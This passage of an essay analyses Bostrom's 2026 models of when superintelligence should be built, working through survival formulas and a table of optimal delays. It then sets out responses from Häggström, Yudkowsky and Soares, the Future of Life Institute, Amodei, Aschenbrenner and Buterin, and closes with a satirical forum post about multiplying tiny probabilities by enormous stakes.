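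A reader could reinstate the recommendation by arguing that a friendly superintelligence with no rivals could do both the policing and the governing. But superintelligence might itself be a black ball. The hypothesis also concerns devastation, which is less severe than extinction. *Civilizational vulnerabilities* summarises devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. Humanity could recover from that, so a high chance of devastation does not imply a high N or h. And since the hypothesis doesn't say when the black ball would be drawn, it can't show that anybody needs to hurry.

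### Bostrom's timing model of 2026

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considered when superintelligence should arrive and mostly favoured speed. He adopted the person-affecting view and left an analysis that includes future generations for later work. He also set aside what he called arcane considerations, such as the possibility that the world is a simulation. He compared the choice to a heart patient's decision about risky surgery. Delay, like refusing the operation, is also unsafe, because about 170,000 people die every day.

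His first model allows only two choices, building superintelligence now or never. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing, Bostrom assumed that everyone would afterwards have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Building it now lengthens the average life if

(1 − S) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever S is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the cure. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

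The second model lets people wait while the risk falls. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5%) and m₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400). The starting risk S₀ shrinks by a constant fraction each year, so after t years it is S₀e^(−kt). The expected number of remaining years for a launch at time t is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − S₀e^(−kt))/m₁

The first term counts the years people live while waiting. The second multiplies the chance of living until the launch by the chance that the launch goes well and by the years it would then bring. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best delay:

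t* = (1/k) × ln[S₀(m₀ + k)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, launching at once is best. The table applies the formula to several cases. For comparison, its last column gives the delay that maximises humanity's chance of survival, assuming the same falling risk and the value of h that Ord's figures imply, 0.08% a year.

| Risk now | Yearly fall in the risk, as a share of what remains | Best delay for people alive now | Best delay for humanity's survival |
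|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | none | 103 years |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 31 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 7.5 years |
| 50% | 1% | none | 194 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 40 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 8.8 years |

The delays of a century or more depend on safety work reducing the risk at the same rate throughout, which is hard to believe. But the two columns give different answers everywhere, even though they use the same estimates of how dangerous superintelligence is, because they differ in what counts as a loss. In Bostrom's column, a person who dies of old age while waiting loses some 1,400 years, whereas in the other, humanity loses nothing when one generation replaces another.

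Ageing has therefore taken nanotechnology's place as the threat. Bostrom's 2.5% a year is more than thirty times the combined yearly risk of all non-AI catastrophes implied by Ord's figures, so leaving out pandemics and war would hardly change the result. Bostrom also wrote that aligned superintelligence (with the goals its makers intended) could counter new bioweapons and help to prevent wars. The argument resembles his earlier case for developing superintelligence before nanotechnology, but he did not cite it. Nanotechnology was the danger in that earlier case, whereas here a footnote on curing disease cites Freitas's book on its medical uses.

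The constant 2.5% annual death rate also overstates the harm of short delays. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day implies about 62 million deaths a year, or 0.76% of the world's population. The rate is lower because most people's risk of dying is concentrated near the end of their remaining 40 years. Using 0.76% in the formula raises the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth a year from eight months to about eleven years. Eleven years is too long, since the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age, but the best delay is probably several years.

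### Refinements, and where to put a pause

Bostrom then changed the assumptions one by one. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, valuing each future year 3% less than the one before lengthens the best delay from eight months to 2.6 years, because distant centuries of life then count for much less. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, the best delay falls to zero. Reluctance to gamble with a life one already has makes it longer again. In most versions the best delay was short. It became long only when the starting risk was very high and safety work progressed at a middling rate, because very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress gains too little from one.

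A later model has two phases. Phase 1 runs until somebody has an artificial general intelligence (AGI) system they could deploy, and phase 2 is any deliberate pause before deploying it widely. Bostrom expected safety work to speed up sharply at the start of phase 2, when researchers can test the real system and use it to help them. He thought the fastest progress might last weeks to months, followed by about a year of good progress, several years of slower progress and then very little. In many cases, the best plan is therefore to pause for months or a few years after the system exists. In some, it is best to hurry through phase 1 to reach the period of rapid safety progress sooner.

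He also modelled safety tests. In this model, the developers don't know at first how dangerous their system is, and give equal odds to seven levels of risk between 1% and 99%. Each time their work has cut the risk by a further fifth, they run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. Just before the first test, they estimate the risk at 40% on average. A pass lowers the estimate to about 24%, and a fail raises it to about 64%. Launching after good results and waiting after bad ones does better than launching on any date fixed in advance, provided that the people in charge would actually wait.

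The paper comes closer to the ordering argument when it discusses systems just short of AGI. Bostrom thought these might make the world more dangerous by spreading bioweapons, enabling swarms of drones or provoking a war. The death rate would then rise during phase 2, and the best pause would be shorter. This is the period of vulnerability from the older argument, except that the weapons now come from weaker AI, with stronger AI as the defence. But if medicine found a treatment for ageing before AGI, it would make sense to wait much longer.

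He was cautious about making recommendations. He wrote that nobody controls the date, and that a badly run pause could move the work into military programmes, let spare computing power build up or become a permanent ban. He thought the least risky pause was one in which a leading developer uses up its own lead, because such a pause ends automatically when a rival catches up. He summarised his position as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave a simpler version of the argument in issue 445 of his newsletter *Import AI*, saying that superintelligence could save and extend lives and is therefore worth pursuing.

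### What the critics said

Most of the objections concern whose interests count. On the LessWrong forum, where Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have staked everything on faint hopes of immortality, and humanity might have died out long ago. The same reader complained that the assumptions determine the answer, because if only living people matter and only AI can make them nearly immortal, a large gamble on AI follows, however elaborate the model.

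Bostrom answered that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thought it might be one component of a more complicated ethics, and worth studying separately for that reason. He also said that governments care far more about their living citizens than about everyone who might be born over millions of years. That is probably true, so the paper is a fair guide to the interests that voters and politicians might act on. But it is a weak guide to what they ought to do, because the model gives no weight to concern for whether humanity has a future, which most people share to some degree.

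The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objected more strongly. He read the paper as a case for racing towards superintelligence, and thought its disclaimers let Bostrom deny making the recommendation readers would take from it. He also argued that hardly anyone would accept a 20% chance, or even a 1% chance, of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He wanted at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anybody builds superintelligence, and noted that Bostrom did not discuss consent.

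Bostrom could accept the demand for consent without changing his formulas, because consent is a separate question from timing. A heart surgeon may calculate the best date for an operation, but the patient decides whether to have it. With superintelligence, however, one group would choose for everybody, and the old and ill have reason to want an earlier date than the young and healthy.

### Stopping, slowing down and speeding up

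Yudkowsky and Soares drew the opposite conclusion in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Bostrom summarises their proposal as a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms, under a treaty with no end date. They still seem to want superintelligence eventually. In online material for the book, they suggest first using genetic engineering to produce exceptionally intelligent people, who could then guide the transition. Yudkowsky is therefore still arguing about which technology should come first, but here it is human genetic enhancement.

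They disagree with Bostrom largely because of their estimate of S. At a 99% risk, launching now would give the average person a remaining life expectancy of 14 years instead of 40, so even a purely self-interested person should refuse. If the risk fell by 1% to 10% of its remaining size each year, the best delay under Bostrom's own formula would be 16 to 36 years. Someone who shares the book's pessimism could therefore want a long delay without caring about future generations.

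The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. Its signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The requirement of public support is close to Häggström's demand for consent. Neither condition sets a date, so the delay could last five years or a century, and the statement does not address the dangers that a superintelligence might have removed in the meantime. That omission matters little on Ord's figures, but it would matter a great deal to someone who expected nanowar within fifteen years.

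Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, moved towards supporting a slower pace of AI development during 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published at the start of the year, he discussed the risks at length but insisted on pressing ahead, ending with "We have no time to lose". Häggström feared that Bostrom's paper would encourage him to go even faster. In September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. These measures would slow AI without stopping it. They fit Bostrom's advice about the final stage fairly well, but that is no evidence that Amodei got the ideas from Bostrom.

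The argument for speed that most resembles the ordering argument is in *Existential Risk and Growth*, a 2020 paper by the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner. As Bostrom describes it, Aschenbrenner thought humanity was in a "time of perils", able to make weapons that could end civilisation but still too poor to pay for much protection against them. Faster growth could shorten this time and improve the long-run chance of survival, even if it raised the danger at first. Bostrom's reasoning in 2002 was much the same, since he also wanted to shorten the period of vulnerability, but in his argument the protection came from a superintelligence rather than from wealth.

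In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner argued that the United States must reach superintelligence before China, because whoever leads will have a decisive military advantage and a comfortable lead would leave time to work on safety. This also resembles the argument for developing superintelligence before nanotechnology, but here the protective technology and the weapon are the same technology in different hands, so a country that hurries to protect itself also gives its rival a reason to hurry. In 2000 the race was between superintelligence and nanotechnology, and funding AI did not make the assembler arrive any sooner.

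Bostrom's 2026 list of ways a pause could backfire contains the plainest recent statement that delay is dangerous. He wrote that a pause would prolong the world's exposure to existing AI and to other risks that more advanced AI could have reduced. He did not estimate the size of this effect. When the argument still involved molecular assemblers, Yudkowsky would have said it accounted for most of the danger of delay.

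### Building the defences first

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a different order in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He argued that people should speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, without handing control to a single authority. He called this defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, and said the "d" could also stand for decentralised, democratic or differential. His examples include cleaner indoor air and faster vaccines against pandemics, more secure software, and tools that help people judge whether a claim is true.

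Buterin's principle is close to Bostrom's differential technological development, but he applied it to avoid the outcome that Bostrom and Yudkowsky once thought necessary. In 2000, superintelligence was attractive largely because a single protector could do everything at once. Buterin distrusts single protectors and wants many separate defences that nobody can turn against the public, which is closer to Freitas's satellites and monitoring machines than to the Sysop.

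Such defences could weaken the case for haste. On the figures above, if better air filters, vaccines and detection removed all the risk that Ord assigns to engineered pandemics, h would fall from about 0.08% to 0.04% a year. People would then give up half as much safety by waiting for a better superintelligence. They would also have some protection without first having to get the goals of a vastly superior mind right.

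Defences of this kind, such as air filters, are weak against a superintelligence that can invent new methods of attack, and they may not be ready if AI arrives within a few years. Buterin allowed for this in January 2025, when he suggested legal liability for harm done with AI and, if that proved too little, a way for international bodies to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. His programme therefore ends, like Bostrom's, in a pause late in AI development, but Buterin would use the earlier years to build defences, while Bostrom would often hurry through them.

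### The argument as a joke

A recent satirical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do the most good with their money and careers, was clearly influenced by the argument. It quotes Yudkowsky's 1999 forecasts and Bostrom's 2002 paragraph on getting superintelligence early, then pretends to follow them to their conclusion. The post reasons that the future might hold 10⁵² lives, a figure from Bostrom's 2013 paper, so even a 1 in 10⁴⁰ chance that rushing to build friendly AI would save them from nanobots would be worth a trillion lives. At $3,000 a life, a price taken from the charity evaluator GiveWell, it concludes that humanity should spend $3 quadrillion on the effort.

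The author then claims at least a 1 in 10⁴⁸ chance of personally creating friendly AI within ten or twenty years, on a budget of $1 million a year. By the post's arithmetic, this would save 10,000 expected lives for $10 million to $20 million, or $1,000 to $2,000 each, which is cheaper than GiveWell's charities.

The joke exposes a real weakness in multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous stakes. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. If such products count, anybody can justify any budget by naming a small enough chance, and nobody can check whether the chance is 10⁻⁴⁰ or 10⁻⁶⁰. The method also can't settle whether to hurry or slow down, because a 1 in 10⁴⁰ chance that rushing causes extinction would equally justify spending $3 quadrillion on going slowly.

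Yudkowsky put the risk at 70% or more and Bostrom at no less than 25%, so neither relied on tiny probabilities. The argument also did not depend on there being 10⁵² future people. With six billion people alive in 1999, a 70% chance that everyone dies is an expected loss of about four billion lives, enough to justify almost any effort that had a fair chance of helping. The urgency would have been reasonable if the estimates had been right.

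The forecasts quoted in the post are a better target for criticism, because Yudkowsky had little evidence for his dates. One reply to the post argues that, in discussing AI risk generally, people give informal estimates the confidence due to the formal methods they merely resemble. A forecast that gives a large probability and a date can at least be proved wrong, unlike a claim of 1 in 10⁴⁰. The joke also doesn't apply to Bostrom's 2026 paper, because that paper gives future generations no weight and works with risks between 1% and 99%.
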